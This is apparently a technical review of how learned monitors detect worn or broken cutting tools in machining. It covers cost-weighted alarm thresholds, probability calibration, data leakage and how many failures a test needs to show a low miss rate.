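### What a learned monitor would have to show

The circular does not specify how a monitor should turn its readings into an alarm. A classifier that continuously reads spindle power could therefore meet the definition of a power monitor, if its maker showed that it responds to worn tools, lost coolant and other causes of damage. Credit would be harder to get for a classifier that uses only vibration or sound. The circular's main text includes vibration among the methods that can earn credit, but the table gives no value for it, so the engine maker would have to agree on one with the FAA.

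Taken together, the FAA circular and the guidelines suggest several things that the maker of a learned monitor would have to do.

- Test it on faults. The maker could cut with deliberately worn and chipped drills and interrupt the coolant, in each alloy and with each type of drill. Process validation already includes test pieces cut under extreme conditions, such as with dull tools.
- Link its output to the metal. Reviewers can compare a power reading with earlier readings from damaged and sound holes. A score of 0.93 would help them only if the maker had cut up test holes and found out what such a score means.
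- Prove it on each machine. If a simple power limit does not transfer between two machines of the same model, the maker cannot assume that a classifier will.
- Keep it fixed. The guidelines put monitoring methods and their acceptance criteria in a control plan, and the shop has to evaluate changes to the process before it adopts them.

The last of these would rule out some designs from research. Veselovac describes a neural network for broaching that sorted tools into new, worn, chipped and broken with 92% success. Its developers retrained it at intervals on signals it had already classified. In a disc factory, each retraining would probably count as a process change, and a network retrained on signals it had misclassified might gradually start to classify worn broaches as normal. The 92% also does not separate misses from false alarms.

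It is unclear whether any machine-learning monitor has received the credit. Neither credit table includes one, and engine makers claim credits in certification documents they do not normally publish.

An engine maker could avoid the question by keeping fixed limits on power and coolant, which receive the credit, and running a classifier beside them that could stop the machine but not override the limits. The classifier might catch a chipped drill point that the power limit misses. But it would add false alarms, each of which would send a disc to review, and it would add nothing to the total credit under the circular's table.

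## Training and choosing a classifier when the two errors cost different amounts

Standard training treats a missed broken drill and a false alarm as equally bad. A shop that knows what each error costs can correct this by weighting the errors during training, by converting the classifier's scores into probabilities and moving the alarm threshold, or by comparing the expected cost of each possible action. These methods produce nearly the same alarms when there is plenty of good data, but some of them make the alarms worse when there are few broken tools to learn from.

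### Turning scores into probabilities

The simplest correction is to keep the training unchanged and set the threshold at the cost-loss ratio, but this needs calibrated probabilities, which many classifiers do not give. A support vector machine, for example, gives each new sample a score that is not a probability but its distance from the boundary that best separates good samples from bad ones, positive on the bad side and negative on the good side.

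Platt scaling converts such a score into a probability by fitting an S-shaped curve to samples whose true state is known, preferably samples that the classifier did not train on:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A × score + B))

If the fit gives A = −2 and B = 4, a sample exactly on the boundary has a 1.8% chance of coming from a bad tool. The pump shop, with its threshold of 20%, should stop at scores above 1.3. The engine shop, with its threshold of 0.4%, should stop at scores above −0.76, so it should stop for some samples on the good side of the boundary.

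With only a few breakages, a curve fitted this way can become far too steep and give probabilities close to 0 or 1. Platt's method therefore fits the curve to targets slightly less extreme than 0 and 1. With ten breakages, the target for the broken tools is 11/12 (about 0.92) instead of 1.

An alternative, isotonic regression, fits a rising staircase instead of an S-curve, so it can follow any rising shape but needs more data. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested both methods on five public datasets, none of them from machining. Liu sorted the predictions into ten equal bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and measured the average gap between the predicted and observed frequencies. For classifiers trained on artificially balanced data, Platt scaling cut this gap from 6.1 to 2.1 percentage points and isotonic regression to 2.5.

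Two things limit how useful this is to a machine shop. Liu held back 30% of the training data to fit the curves, so a shop with 17 recorded breakages would have about five to fit them with. The bands are also far too wide for the engine shop, whose 0.4% threshold lies well inside the lowest one. A monitor could report a probability of 0.4% when the true figure is 2% and still score well.

### Class weights and resampling

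Engineers can also put the costs into the training itself. Training minimises a total penalty over all samples, and a class weight multiplies the penalty for errors on bad tools. If the classifier is flexible enough and has enough data, a weight of w multiplies the odds it gives by w:

weighted odds = w × true odds

With the usual cut-off of 50%, the monitor then raises an alarm when the true probability exceeds 1 / (1 + w). Setting w to the net cost of a miss divided by the cost of a stop gives 4 for the pump shop and 249 for the engine shop, so alarms start at 20% and 0.4%. The cost-loss rule gives the same thresholds without weights. Weighting moves the threshold but does not change how the classifier ranks the tools.

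Engineers should therefore either weight the training or adjust the threshold, but not both. If the pump shop trains with a weight of 4 and also sets the threshold at 20%, it counts its costs twice and stops the machine when the true probability of a worn tool reaches only 5.9%.

Moving the threshold is usually more convenient than weighting the errors in training, because a shop can change the threshold at any time. The bracket machine's best threshold is 98% on a night with a gauge and may be as low as 2.4% during the day. A timer can switch between the two thresholds, but training with different weights would require two classifiers.

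Weights can still improve a classifier that is too simple to fit all the data, because they make it fit the bad tools better and the good ones less well. They may do little for a large neural network that already fits every training sample, because hardly any error is left for the weights to multiply.

Resampling changes the training data instead of the penalties. Including each breakage four times has about the same effect as giving it a weight of 4. Undersampling removes good cuts until the classes balance. The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) creates new bad samples by interpolating between two similar real ones. A point halfway between the signals of a chipped tooth and a snapped cutter may not match any real breakage.

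Liu compared these methods on the same five datasets.

| Training data | Average calibration gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.2 |
| Class weights | 5.8 |
| SMOTE | 6.1 |
| Copied bad samples | 6.4 |
| Undersampled | 18.6 |

Undersampling did the most harm where bad cases were rarest. On a dataset with 34 bad cases in 2,417, it left about 50 training samples, and the gap grew from 0.8 to 39.5 points. Yet the F1-score at the default cut-off rose under every form of resampling, so a team that reported only that score would have seen an improvement. A base-rate formula like Elkan's can correct the probabilities after undersampling, but Liu found that it does not work after SMOTE, because the synthetic samples change the bad class's feature distribution as well as its frequency.

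*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, concludes that tuning the threshold achieves the same shift as SMOTE without distorting the predicted probabilities. None of the 71 empirical studies it examined reported a measure of calibration. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that predict patients' risks. Neither covers machining, but the argument depends on class frequencies, not on what the classes are. The practical advice is to train a tool monitor on the data as they are, recalibrate it, and move the threshold.

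### Seventeen breakages in generator rotors

In 2020 a research team built a breakage detector for a milling cutter, using a support vector machine with class weights. The cutter is a large disc with 36 carbide inserts, and a factory uses it to mill long slots in the heavy steel rotors of power-station generators. The team fixed an acoustic emission sensor to the workpiece and afterwards measured 234 cutting edges under a microscope. Seventeen had lost more than 1 mm, the factory's limit. The team then searched the recordings for short bursts above 200 kHz, which appeared when an edge broke, and found 17 bursts. For comparison it took 2,250 normal samples from one slot cut with intact edges.

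Because accuracy misleads with so few breakages, the team tried many combinations of weights and compared the detection rate with the false alarm rate.

| Setting | Weight on a breakage relative to a normal sample | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Missed, of 17 | False alarms, of 2,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 2.8 | 91.18% | 0.03% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Alternative | 23 | 93.53% | 0.64% | 1.1 | 14.5 |
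| No misses | Not stated | 100% | Over 15.57% | 0 | Over 350 |

The team preferred the first setting because the alternative avoided few misses and caused many more false alarms. It did not state what either error costs. The alternative gives 13.9 more false alarms and 0.4 fewer misses, or about 35 more false alarms for each miss avoided, so the chosen setting is cheaper only if a miss costs less than about 35 false alarms. If a false alarm stops the machine at a cost of €200, the break-even cost of a miss is about €7,000. A broken insert that gouges a generator rotor could easily cost more. Catching every breakage would cause at least 305 further false alarms for each additional miss avoided.

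The number of false alarms for each miss avoided also depends on the ratio of normal samples to breakages. The normal samples all came from one slot, while the breakages came from five experiments. If the factory records ten times as many normal samples for each breakage, the same two rates give 350 false alarms for each miss avoided, and the team's choice looks much better.

The detection rates are probably too high. In each of ten rounds, the team trained the classifier on ten breakages and held back seven, but scored it on all 17. If the classifier got every training breakage right, the average of 1.5 misses per round fell entirely among the seven new ones, and the miss rate was 21% instead of the reported 9%. By the same reasoning, the false alarm rate on new samples could be up to 0.24% for the chosen setting and 5.8% for the alternative. The team also used these scores to choose the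 weights.

Even the advantage of the alternative is uncertain, because the difference of 0.4 misses per round comes from 15 misses against 11 over ten rounds. Those rounds also reshuffled the same 17 breakages.

### Choosing an action from several wear classes

A monitor with several wear classes can calculate the expected cost of each action and choose the cheapest, instead of comparing one probability with one threshold. The first row of the table below gives example probabilities for four wear classes, and the other rows give the cost of each action for a tool in each class.

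| | Fresh | Progressive wear | Accelerated wear | Worn | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 45% | 35% | 15% | |
| Keep cutting | €0 | €0 | €30 | €200 | €40.50 |
| Change the tool | €40 | €30 | €15 | €10 | €22.25 |

Changing the tool has the lower expected cost because a worn tool would do so much damage, even though the most probable class is progressive wear, in which the shop should keep cutting. If a worn tool did only €50 of damage, the expected cost of cutting on would fall to €18 and the shop should keep the tool.

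*A Multi-State Diagnosis and Prognosis Framework with Feature Learning* applies this rule to gun drilling, the drilling of deep, narrow holes, in a nickel alloy. It uses the classes in the table, with borders at 100, 200 and 300 micrometres of flank wear. The classifier is a deep belief network, an early kind of deep network that first learns features from unlabelled data.

Because real costs are hard to obtain, an evolutionary algorithm searched for the cost values that gave the highest G-mean on the training data. The G-mean combines, with equal weight, the detection rate and the share of good cases that the classifier passes. The method is therefore cost-sensitive only in that its formula contains costs, and the balance between the two errors does not depend on what they cost a particular shop. On the bell curves used earlier, the highest G-mean falls at the original setting, which was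 worth very little to the pump shop.

The network reached 93.9% accuracy, compared with 88.9% for gradient boosting (a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before), 86.1% for nearest neighbours and 71.3% for a support vector machine. But the other classifiers ran with default settings, and the samples from 20 drills were split at random between the training and test sets, so the classifiers had already trained on very similar samples from the same drills. The four classes were also nearly equal in size, unlike those on a production line.

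### When the data contain too little heavy wear

Adjusting weights and thresholds cannot supply information that the signals and training data lack. *Trustworthy Multimodal Tool-Wear Prediction* (2026) shows the effect of having too little information. It uses the public MATWI dataset, which covers 17 milling inserts from new to the end of their lives, with a photograph of the cutting edge and recordings of force, vibration and sound for each cut. The study used six tools for training, three for tuning and four others for testing.

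The model's estimates of flank wear were off by 30.9 micrometres on average, compared with 51.4 using images alone and 68.3 using sensors alone. But on test cuts with at least 200 micrometres of wear, its estimates averaged 154 micrometres, while the true average was 239. Its average error on those cuts was 85.5 micrometres, compared with 21.3 on less worn tools.

The study then tried to repair this in three ways at once.

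- It resampled the training data by adding slightly altered copies of the heavily worn cuts.
- It gave errors on heavy wear more weight during training.
- It shifted the upper estimates afterwards to match held-back data.

Together, these measures cut the error on worn tools by 18%, to 70.1 micrometres, but raised the error on healthy tools by almost half, to 31.1 micrometres. Weighting alone did slightly better on worn tools, at 67.0 micrometres. The starting model already used mild weights; without them, the error on worn tools was 141.9 micrometres. Mild weighting was well worth using because it reduced the error on both worn and healthy tools. Stronger measures mostly pushed all the estimates upwards.

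The average estimate for each band of true wear shows why no amount of pushing would be enough.

| True wear (micrometres) | Test cuts | Average estimate (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 235 | 83 |
| 100–199 | 103 | 136 |
| 200–299 | 54 | 159 |
| 300–449 | 3 | 92 |
| 450 or more | 1 | 97 |

With an alarm at 200 micrometres, the model and its repaired version both missed all 58 worn cuts and raised no false alarms. This is partly because the trigger was set equal to the limit. A trigger of 150 would catch many of the cuts in the 200–299 band and cause some early tool changes. But the model barely distinguishes the four most worn cuts from cuts with nearly new tools, and a trigger low enough to catch them would also stop many good cuts.

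Heavier weights cannot help with those four, because they make the model count the same heavily worn cuts more often, and only two of the six training tools reached 300 micrometres. If another tool wears in a way that produces different images and signals, counting the first two a hundred times adds no information about it. The study also trained the model to overestimate, so that nine in ten true values should fall below its estimate. The average estimate for worn tools rose from about 153 to 306 micrometres, well above the true average of 239, and the average error was still 85.

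The study concludes that the shortage of heavy wear in the data causes the bias. All six kinds of model underestimated wear on worn tools, by 69 to 127 micrometres. Using only one of the two steels, which removed some worn cuts from training, increased the underestimate from 85 to 106 micrometres. This makes the conclusion plausible but does not prove it, because nobody added more data from heavily worn tools to see whether the bias shrank. The images may also contribute to the bias. The sensor-only model had a smaller error in the 200–299 band than the combined model (54 micrometres against 68), although it did much worse on nearly new tools.

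A second classifier in the study shows the opposite case, in which the signals held enough information but the threshold was too high. Its task was to flag cuts whose type of wear called for an inspection. Training had given these cuts almost four times the weight of the others, yet at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier caught only 21 of 116. At 0.3 it caught 76, with the same three false alarms among 280 normal cuts. Engineers can easily run this test on any classifier before they pay for new data. If a lower threshold adds many hits and few false alarms, the signals are good enough.

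### Learning only normal cutting

A shop with almost no breakages to learn from can train a one-class model, which learns what normal cutting looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. Zeleny and Gawron trained theirs on 5,000 normal broaching strokes. Their model, an autoencoder, compresses each stroke's vibration picture from 45,000 numbers to 16 and then rebuilds it. Because 16 numbers are only enough to capture the patterns that normal strokes share, the model rebuilds unfamiliar strokes less accurately.

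The test was fairer than most because the training strokes came from an earlier period than the test strokes, with tool changes and wear in between. But the abnormal strokes were cases of unusual vibration rather than broken tools, and one of the researchers labelled them by looking at the same kind of picture that the model takes as input. Both the researcher and the model would therefore class a fault as normal if it didn't show in the picture.

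Testing a classifier trained only on normal cuts still requires examples of bad tools, because normal data cannot be used to measure how many bad tools it misses. Normal data can be used to set the false alarm rate, for example by placing the threshold so that 0.5% of normal cuts exceed it. But that rate may not hold on new tools, as Silva and colleagues found with their drills.

Zeleny and Gawron used labelled strokes to choose the threshold with the highest F1-score. This choice also implies a ratio between the cost of missing a bad stroke and the cost of a stop. For calibrated probabilities, the threshold that gives the highest F1-score is half the highest F1-score. Their best method had an F1-score of 0.91, so its threshold corresponds to a probability of about 46%. That threshold is right for a shop in which missing a bad stroke costs about 2.2 times as much as a stop. A shop could instead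 use the same labelled strokes to choose the threshold that costs it least.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A monitor does not have to choose between stopping and cutting on. It can also ask a person to look, for instance at a camera image taken between two parts. Suppose that a look costs R and always reveals the tool's true state. Looking then costs R, plus the cost of a stop if the tool is bad. It is the cheapest option when the probability of a bad tool lies between

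R / (L − C) and 1 − R / C

If inspecting a tool costs €5, the pump shop should inspect when the estimated probability that the tool is worn is between 6% and 75%, and the engine shop when it is between 0.01% and 97.5%. The range narrows as inspection becomes more expensive. For the pump shop it disappears at €16, where the best rule is again to stop the machine when the probability reaches 20%.

The referral rule that Chen and colleagues use flagged 9 of the 10 errors in 920 test predictions, along with 31 correct predictions. On another milling dataset, with different materials and sensors, it flagged 45 of the 146 records for checking. These included 24 of the 25 errors, among them all nine badly worn tools that the classifier had put in a milder class. Both tests used data from the same tools or runs for both training and testing, so they do not show how well the rule works on a new tool.

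The rule's confidence limit of 0.85 also treats both errors alike. A tool that the monitor classifies as moderately worn with 90% confidence passes without a check, although the chance that it is badly worn could be as high as 10%. That risk suits the pump shop, but the engine shop would need a check at a small fraction of it. The engine shop should therefore decide whether to check a tool from the probability that it is badly worn, not from the monitor's confidence in its classification.

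A case can be uncertain because the signals of good and bad tools overlap or because the conditions are new to the monitor, as with a new alloy. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), classifiers made the fewest costly errors when they used the total of both kinds of uncertainty to choose which cases to leave undecided, and when the measure of uncertainty matched the way the task counts errors. The tests used public data on forests and poker hands, not tools.

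Three engineers, each with more than ten years of experience, rated reports from Chen and colleagues' system on how confident they would feel in deciding about the tool. A plain list of the readings scored 2.98 out of 5, a fixed template that grouped the evidence for and against scored 3.58, and a report written by a language model scored 3.92. Grouping the evidence brought most of the gain, and a template is easier to approve than a language model. The engineers only rated the reports, so the test does not show that the higher-rated reports would lead to better decisions.

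### How the kinds of classifier compare

A fair comparison of detectors uses their detection rates at the same false alarm rate, but none of these studies compares all the main kinds this way. The closest results come from different machines and different faults.

| Classifier | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, rotor milling | 94% | 0.6% | New and training samples together |
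| Tree ensemble, *Trustworthy Multimodal Tool-Wear Prediction* | 66% | 1.1% | Four new tools |
| One-class autoencoder, Zeleny and Gawron | 91% | About 0.1–0.2% | Later strokes on the same machine |
| Tree ensemble, Silva and colleagues | 8 of 17 drills | 4 of 17 drills | Each drill in turn, as a new tool |
| One-class autoencoder, Silva and colleagues | 17 of 17 drills | 8 of 17 drills | Each drill in turn, as a new tool |

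Only the two rows for drills come from the same test, in which the autoencoder made more detections but also raised more false alarms. These rows do not show which model is better, because either might match the other at a different threshold.

Studies of accuracy suggest that the kind of classifier matters less than the data. Chen and colleagues tuned six kinds of deep network on the same features, and the networks' F1-scores ranged from 94.3% to 98.3%, a far smaller difference than the drop on an unseen tool. Yin and Ko's support vector machine performed similarly to a deep network at the spindle speed it had trained on. At other speeds it failed badly, while the ordinary deep network still reached 58% to 74%. The support vector machine trained in 4 seconds and the network that adapts to new conditions took 167, but the networks were many times faster once trained.

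A simple classifier can also look better than it is. Kheir-Eddine, Banf and Steinhagen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence based tool wear and defect prediction*, fitted an accelerometer to a machine that mills the edges of large steel tubes for welding. They compared one-second samples from the first five minutes of a 25-minute cut, when the blades were fresh, with samples from the last five. A support vector machine told them apart with 98% accuracy and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with 95%. There were only 300 samples of each class, which shows how little data such classifiers can need. But other things besides wear could have changed during the cut. The signal weakened for a while in the middle, which the team attributed to the workpiece or the machine's alignment, and a classifier could learn a difference of that kind instead of wear.

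The table below compares the classifier families on the other factors a shop has to weigh. The comparison is a judgement based on these studies and on how the methods work.

| Family | Bad examples needed | Quality of probabilities | What explains an alarm | Freezing for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal envelope | None | Gives none | The curve and the limit it crossed | Easy, a few numbers for each job |
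| Nearest neighbour | Several of each fault | Coarse steps | The most similar stored cuts | Easy, if nobody adds samples |
| Support vector machine | Tens, under fixed conditions | Usable after Platt scaling | Little | Easy, but a new speed may need new training |
| Tree ensemble | Tens to hundreds | Fair for random forests, overconfident for boosting | Which signal features counted most | Easy to fix, too large to check by reading |
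| Deep network | Hundreds, from many tools | Usually needs recalibration | Little without added analysis | Easy to fix, needs the widest testing |
| One-class model | None to train, some to set the threshold | Gives none without bad examples | Where the signal departs from normal | Easy to fix, but normal cutting drifts |

The differences in probabilities matter most at low thresholds. In Liu's tests, the average calibration gap was 2.3 percentage points for random forests and 8.2 for boosted trees, and more rounds of boosting widened the boosted trees' gap. But those forests had 120 trees, each grown until it fitted its training sample, so their probabilities moved in steps of roughly 0.8 points. One tree's vote for "broken" would put a tool above the engine shop's threshold. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the five nearest stored cuts can only give probabilities of 0%, 20%, 40%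 and so on. It would need at least 250 neighbours to give a probability of 0.4%.

Any of these models can run with fixed settings, so freezing alone is not a reason to choose one over another. They differ in how much a reviewer can learn by inspecting the frozen model instead of testing it.

### Choosing for three kinds of job

A line that mass-produces cheap parts, such as one that drills the same pump housing all year, runs under steady conditions and eventually records hundreds of breakages. The sensible first choice is an envelope on spindle power. If that stops too many good tools, the next step is a random forest or a support vector machine, trained without rebalancing the classes, recalibrated, and set to stop the machine when the predicted probability of breakage reaches 20%. For the monitor in the earlier example, moving the threshold from its original setting to the best one saves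 the shop about €13,000 in 20,000 operations. A new classifier would have to be much better than the current one to save as much. A deep network is worth considering only if the line often changes speed or material.

In a shop that cuts one-off moulds unattended, every job is different, so there are neither breakages to learn from nor a long record of normal cutting, and the shop cannot properly train any of the learned models. It also needs an extremely low false alarm rate. A monitor that checks the tool once a second through 20 hours of cutting makes 72,000 classifications. The limit of 0.45 false alarms per job for a €20,000 part then allows a false alarm rate of about six in a million. The rotor classifier's rate of 0.03% would give about 20 false alarms per job.

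Ritou and colleagues' method suits this work better because its estimates hardly depend on the cutting path. The shop can set it to keep false alarms below a chosen limit and add a second check, such as a laser measurement of the tool, before the machine stops for the night. A learned model could become useful later if the shop pools recordings from many jobs and tests the model on jobs left out of its training.

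**Engine discs.** The fixed limits on power and coolant should stay, with a learned model added to catch faults they miss. Unlike the mould shop, the engine maker can create its own examples of faults, since it would have to drill and cut up faulty test holes for approval anyway.

A nearest-neighbour classifier suits these conditions better than you might expect from such a simple method. After an alarm, it can show reviewers the test holes with the most similar signals and what their metal looked like. If a signal is unlike any in the library, the hole can go straight to a person. The classifier's coarse probabilities matter less here because the better rule for such parts is a cap on the miss rate, which requires only ranking holes by their distance to the damaged and sound test holes. The engine maker would have to build a separate library for each alloy, type of drill and machine, and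 treat every addition to a library as a change to the process.

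## How much testing it takes to show a low miss rate

A shop can test a classifier on ten broken tools, see it catch all ten, and still know little about its miss rate. A monitor that misses one broken tool in five would catch ten in a row about 11% of the time. A test with few bad tools can't measure the miss rate precisely, and machining tests usually include few.

### What a perfect score proves

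Suppose a monitor has a true miss rate m and meets n bad tools, each an independent trial. The chance that it catches all of them is

(1 − m)^n

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a monitor catches all n worn tools in a test, the shop can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because a monitor with a higher miss rate would catch all n less than one time in 20. For more than about 30 tools, this limit is approximately 3/n.

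Quality engineers use the same formula to choose sample sizes. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, calls it the success run theorem, and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009) covers samples with no failures. If the monitor misses any worn tools, the test has to be larger to support the same claim.

| Miss rate to show | Bad tools if none missed | If one missed | If two missed |
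|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 6,290 |

The rotor-milling study had 17 breakages, so even a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below about 16%. One miss raises the bound to 25%. Silva and colleagues also had 17 drills, so their autoencoder, which missed none, could still have a true miss rate of one failing drill in seven. It raised false alarms on 8 of the 17 drills, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 72%.

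On the crankshaft line described earlier, where 0.19% of parts had a breakage, collecting 59 breakages would take about 31,000 crankshafts, and collecting 299 would take about 157,000. Safety claims need far more breakages. In the earlier example, showing the 0.01% miss rate that would fit performance level d takes about 30,000 dangerous breaks, or three million hours of machining at one break per 100 hours.

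A low false alarm rate is easier to show than a low miss rate because good tools are plentiful. Seven jobs in a row without a false alarm would be enough for the mould shop that could tolerate 0.45 per job.

### Why a thousand windows can be one trial

The formula assumes independent trials, but windows of signal from one tool are not independent because they share the same edge, workpiece and sensor mounting. If the monitor misses a chipped edge in one second, it will probably miss it in the next.

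Suppose ten tools break and the monitor catches all 60 one-second windows from each. Counted as 600 trials, the result puts the miss rate below 0.5%. Counted as ten tools, it puts it below 26%. The truth depends on how closely the results within one tool agree. With k windows per tool and a correlation r between them (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always agree), the effective number of trials is roughly

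total windows / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5, the 600 windows are equivalent to about 20 independent trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 14%. A test without misses gives no way to estimate r, so counting each tool as one trial is the safe choice.

Results from different tools can also be correlated. Fifty-nine inserts from one box, all cutting the same bar of steel, provide less independent evidence than 59 inserts that a shop used over a year.

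### How test data leak into training

Data leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the classifier during training, so the test partly measures memorization. In *Machine Learning in CNC Machining* (2022), von Hahn and Mechefske report seeing many cases of it in peer-reviewed papers and describe three ways it happens.

- Random splitting. In a milling dataset with several cuts per tool, a random split puts worn cuts from the same tool in both the training set and the test set. If a team holds back a random 20% of passes, 96% of the test passes have an immediate neighbour in the training set.
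- Preparing the data before the split. If a team adds one altered copy of every sample and then holds back 20%, four in five test samples have their twin in the training set. SMOTE and copied samples cause the same problem, and even scaling the signals with the test data included leaks a little.
- Choosing features on all the data. The chosen features then suit the test tools as well as the training tools.

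The remedy is to split the data by tool first and do everything else on the training tools only. *Effects of Tool Wear on the Surface Texture in Turning* did this with 12 tools, each measured three times in each of nine states of wear. In each round, the team left out one tool and selected the features again without it.

Chen and colleagues' F1-scores depended heavily on how the data were split. The score was 98.4% with a random split by pass, but averaged 55.9% on an unseen cutter (47%, 65% and 56% for the three cutters). In the random split, each test case was a run of seven passes, most of which also appeared in training cases.

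Only part of the drop is due to leakage, because the model was also trained on two cutters instead of three. Late in its life, the third cutter vibrated about 1.7 times as strongly as the other two, so a model trained on those two had no example of this. But a shop's next tool will never be in the training data, so 56% is the better guide.

### What the public datasets can show

Researchers often test on the same few public datasets, which contain many samples but few tools. PHM Society (2010) set a contest to predict the remaining life of a 6 mm carbide cutter. According to IEEE DataPort's *2010 PHM Society Conference Data Challenge*, the data cover six cutters, but the organisers released only three for training, each with a wear record. NASA's *Prognostics Center of Excellence Data Set Repository* hosts the other dataset that many papers use, which comes from the University of California,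 Berkeley. It covers 16 tools that cut cast iron or steel at two feeds and two depths, and only seven of them became fully worn.

Piecuch and Żabiński (2025), in *A new open dataset from a milling process*, add 14 tools run until failure, with vibration and current signals.

| Dataset | Tools | Bad tools for a test | Bound after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHM 2010, with wear records | 3 | 3 | 63% |
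| Berkeley and NASA | 16 | 7 | 35% |
| Dreyer and colleagues, micro-milling | 6 | 6 | 39% |
| Piecuch and Żabiński | 14 | 14 | 19% |
| Silva and colleagues, drilling | 17 | 17 | 16% |

The last column gives the best case, in which every bad tool is used once as an unseen test tool. No result on any one of these datasets can show a miss rate below 5%, however many windows a team cuts from the signals. Von Hahn and Mechefske cut 9,040 windows from the Berkeley data, but they had only seven worn tools. The datasets are useful for comparing methods, as long as every method is tested on the same unseen tools.

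### New batches, machines and speeds

A bound also holds only for conditions like those of the test. A harder batch of steel raises the cutting force much as wear does. A new supplier's inserts may have a different shape or coating, so a healthy edge gives a different signal. Another machine vibrates differently, and a new speed changes the vibration frequencies. Yin and Ko's classifier fell from 99% to 24% when only the speed changed.

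A monitor that catches every broken tool in nine batches of steel out of ten, but misses half of them in the tenth, has an average miss rate of 5%. Its chance of catching all 59 broken tools in a test depends on which batches those tools were cutting.

| Source of the 59 broken tools | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|
| One batch | 90% |
| Ten batches, about six tools from each | 35% |
| 59 different batches | 5% |

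Only the last test gives the protection calculated with the formula. A shop that cannot wait for 59 batches should at least spread its test over as many as it can and report how many it used.

*A Lightweight Hybrid Approach for Milling Force Reconstruction from Internal Machine Signals* (2026) applies the same idea to set-ups. It sorted 1,391 cutting runs into 74 groups, each with identical conditions, and used each group for either training or testing, but not both. The tools were all unworn, so it tests force estimates, not wear detection.

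A change of machine is a harder test for a model. In *Data-driven tool wear prediction in milling*, Hirsch and Friedrich put one accelerometer inside a tool holder and milled hardened steel using 12 mm carbide cutters with coolant, as in a factory. An operator judged when each cutter was worn out. They trained models on data from whole tool lives on one machine, then applied them unchanged to a second, less rigid machine.

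| Tools in training | Accuracy on the same machine | Accuracy on the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.2% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 74.9% |

These results come from Hirsch and Friedrich's best model, a deep network. On the second machine, no model recognised the wear of every tool correctly, and they conclude that a new machine needs its own training data.

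The 99.1% accuracy probably comes from a single test tool, since three tools made up 60% of their data. They also kept the version of each model that scored best on the test tools, which tends to raise the reported accuracy. The drop to 74.9% is doubtful as well. Three of the four results for models trained on four tools match, to the third decimal, results for models trained on one tool, which looks like a copying error. So there is no firm evidence that training on extra tools from the first machine lowered accuracy on the second. A shop also can't work out a miss rate from either column, because accuracy combines misses and false alarms.

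### Evidence from factories

Von Hahn and Mechefske had the most realistic data. A manufacturer of small ball valves recorded spindle current on one CNC machine for 27 days while it made 5,600 parts from many metals. The team studied the roughing tool. Of its 35 inserts, 11 wore out, and operators logged each change. The team labelled the last 15 cuts before each worn-out insert was changed as worn and removed cuts with breakages, so the results don't cover breakage.

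A random forest did best of the eight kinds of simple classifier compared, with no insert used in both training and testing. In the worst of its ten test rounds, it caught 90.3% of cuts made with a worn insert and passed 98.3% of the rest. Since 2.7% of cuts were made with a worn insert, about six in ten alarms would be correct at those rates.

Counted by tool, the result is much less certain.

- With 11 worn inserts in ten rounds, the 90.3% comes from only one or two inserts. Even if the classifier had caught all 11, the bound would be 24%.
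- An insert made about 150 cuts on average. A false alarm rate of 1.7% per cut would give about nine inserts in ten at least one false alarm while they were still good, if errors were independent. Clustered errors would affect fewer.
- The team trained more than 230,000 models and picked the best by its average score on the test rounds. It also set the alarm threshold on the test data of the worst round. Both choices make the result look better than it would on new inserts.

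The abstract describes the results as suitable for production, but the discussion says only that the worst-case performance "approaches acceptability". The team had not yet deployed the classifier.

In the same year, another 79 roughing tools wore out unrecorded because the data had to be collected by hand. If the factory had recorded all 90 and the classifier had caught every one, the upper bound on the miss rate would have been 3.3%. Automatic recording would have improved the evidence more than any change of classifier.

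Kheir-Eddine and colleagues also used data from a real production run and reached 98% accuracy, but the data came from a single set of blades. They held back a quarter of their one-second windows for testing, so the training and test data both contained windows from the same blades. Correctly recognising one worn set shows only that the miss rate is below 95%.

The study by Dreyer and colleagues was not a factory trial, although its title includes the words "in production". They ran six cutters to the end of their lives on their micro-milling machine, then trained on four and tested on the other two, in all 15 combinations. The best F1-score was 73.5%. When they replayed the recordings through the whole system as if the machine were cutting, the score rose to 89.4%, but they explain that the model in this replay had trained on all six tools. Only the lower figure therefore estimates how it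 would do on a new tool.

The replay does show the computer is fast enough. A result took 245 milliseconds on average and 370 at most, excluding the time to record and store the signals, while at least 1.35 seconds passed between cuts. But the system gave no result for very short cuts, which made up about 13% of milling time. If a tool broke during one of these cuts, a factory trial would have to count it as a miss unless a later cut revealed the break in time.

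### A test plan

A shop or supplier can avoid most of these problems by testing in this order.

1. Count by tool. Before the test, write down what makes a tool bad, how soon an alarm must come to count as a hit, and how early it can come before it counts as false.
2. Hold out whole tools and whole batches. Split the recordings before any scaling, copying or choice of features. If the monitor will run on several machines, hold out a machine too.
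3. Run the monitor silently beside the present practice. It records its alarms but cannot stop the machine, and the shop changes tools as before. Someone has to examine every tool that comes out, because a shop that looks only at tools with alarms will never see a miss. Scheduled changes remove most tools before they wear out, so the shop may have to run some longer on scrap material, or add deliberately dull tools as engine makers do.
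4. Set the threshold on separate data. The first part of the silent run can serve for this. The shop then fixes the threshold and tests it on tools from the second part.
5. Give intervals for both rates, with the number of bad tools, good tools and batches behind them.
6. Retest after any change of process or model, including new inserts, a new alloy, a spindle repair or a retrained classifier.
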